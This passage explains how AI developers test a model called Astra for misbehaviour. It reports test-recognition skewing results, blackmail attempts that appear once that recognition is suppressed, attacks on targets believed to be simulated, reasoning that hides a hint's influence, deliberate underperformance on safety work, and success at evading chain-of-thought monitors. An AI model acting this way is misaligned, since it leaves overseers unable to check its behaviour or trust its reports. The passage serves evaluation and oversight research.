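OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by replaying real tasks to make its tests more realistic. To check this, it showed another model pairs of transcripts, one original and one replayed, and asked which was real. The judge chose the replayed version 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would have meant it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested. In the remaining tasks, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence, but it can't rule out cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

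Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. OpenAI's account of measuring alignment describes a later study in which models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising and thinks part of the explanation is what a model believes a test is for. A model may well be careless if it believes that nothing around it is real. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. That supports the kind of comparison OpenAI made between its two Astra models. It is less reassuring about a model that deliberately saves its bad behaviour for real use, because the study looked at ignored warnings, which are fairly easy to notice in ordinary work.

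The UK institute's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. It may have attacked outside targets only because it knew they weren't real. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a simulation can still do real harm if that belief is sometimes wrong. In earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond their task.

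### Suppressing the recognition

If a model's awareness of a test distorts the result, testers can try to remove that awareness. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with steering, the method that *AxBench* compared with prompting. Engineers weaken a concept by subtracting the list of numbers that represents it from the model's activations.

One way to find that list for test recognition is to compare the average activations on prompts that look like tests with those on prompts that look like real use. The testers then rerun the staged situations, subtracting the list while the model reads and writes, and count how often the model misbehaves.

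This raised the model's rate of misbehaviour from zero to about 8 per cent. Anthropic later suppressed words such as "fake", which similarly led to some blackmail attempts. The model's good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the tests.

Although this was a white-box method, its evidence was a count of what the model did, and the researchers didn't need to know how the model decided on blackmail. Choosing the wrong pattern to subtract would also have been less dangerous here than in a method that reads a model's aims directly, because the testers could check whether the model's writing still mentioned tests.

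Anthropic designed the situations to tempt the model, so the 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often it misbehaves in real use. Steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to tests. Testers can check for that by making changes of the same size in random directions and seeing whether the model misbehaves just as often. It is harder to rule out that they have underestimated the problem, which will happen if the model also recognises tests through some other pattern, because some of its good behaviour will still depend on recognising the test.

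### What Astra's reasoning no longer shows

Testers can also draw evidence from the chain of thought, the reasoning that models like Astra write before they answer. Reading it requires no access to the weights. It can show that an agent considered a restriction and decided to ignore it, or that the agent suspected it was being tested. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" safeguard.

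OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested this by giving a second model, the monitor, Astra's reasoning and asking it a question about what Astra had done. In one kind of test, researchers added a hint to the task and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. Monitors learned less from Astra's reasoning mainly because it was shorter, and sometimes nearly empty. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra's reasoning was longer. But on some health questions, the hint changed Astra's answers while the reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the hint.

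Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. According to the system card, the UK institute's tests suggest that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra is also better at controlling how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection by monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and GPT-6.2 Astra did better in some tests.

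These changes weaken the case for relying on Astra. The count of how often Astra recognises tests includes only cases where it writes that it has recognised one, and a model that writes less may leave out more of its suspicions. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may have missed more of its oversteps, and part of the fall from 73 flags to 34 may not be an improvement in behaviour. The test with the planted hacking target is less affected, since an attack on the target is visible in what the agent does.

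Monitors can still watch actions, and OpenAI found that most highly destructive ones would be obvious even without access to the model's reasoning. Astra's actions alone made it easier to tell what it had done than the older model's did. Actions are much less informative when the harm is a job done badly. If an agent does poor safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. Shorter reasoning therefore matters little to a business that uses Astra to fill in spreadsheets and checks the totals, but a laboratory that wants Astra to evaluate the safety of other models loses one of its few ways to tell an honest failure from a deliberate one.

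OpenAI hasn't found the cause of the greater control. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning by much, and quite confident that changes to the model's design didn't cause it. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a wider worry about that design. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models did all their reasoning where nobody could read it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning open to monitoring.

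OpenAI says it will not accept a decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations. It is looking at alternatives, including activation monitoring. If activation monitoring replaces written reasoning, developers will depend more on white-box methods to establish that a model is safe to use, although they may still be far from understanding the whole model.
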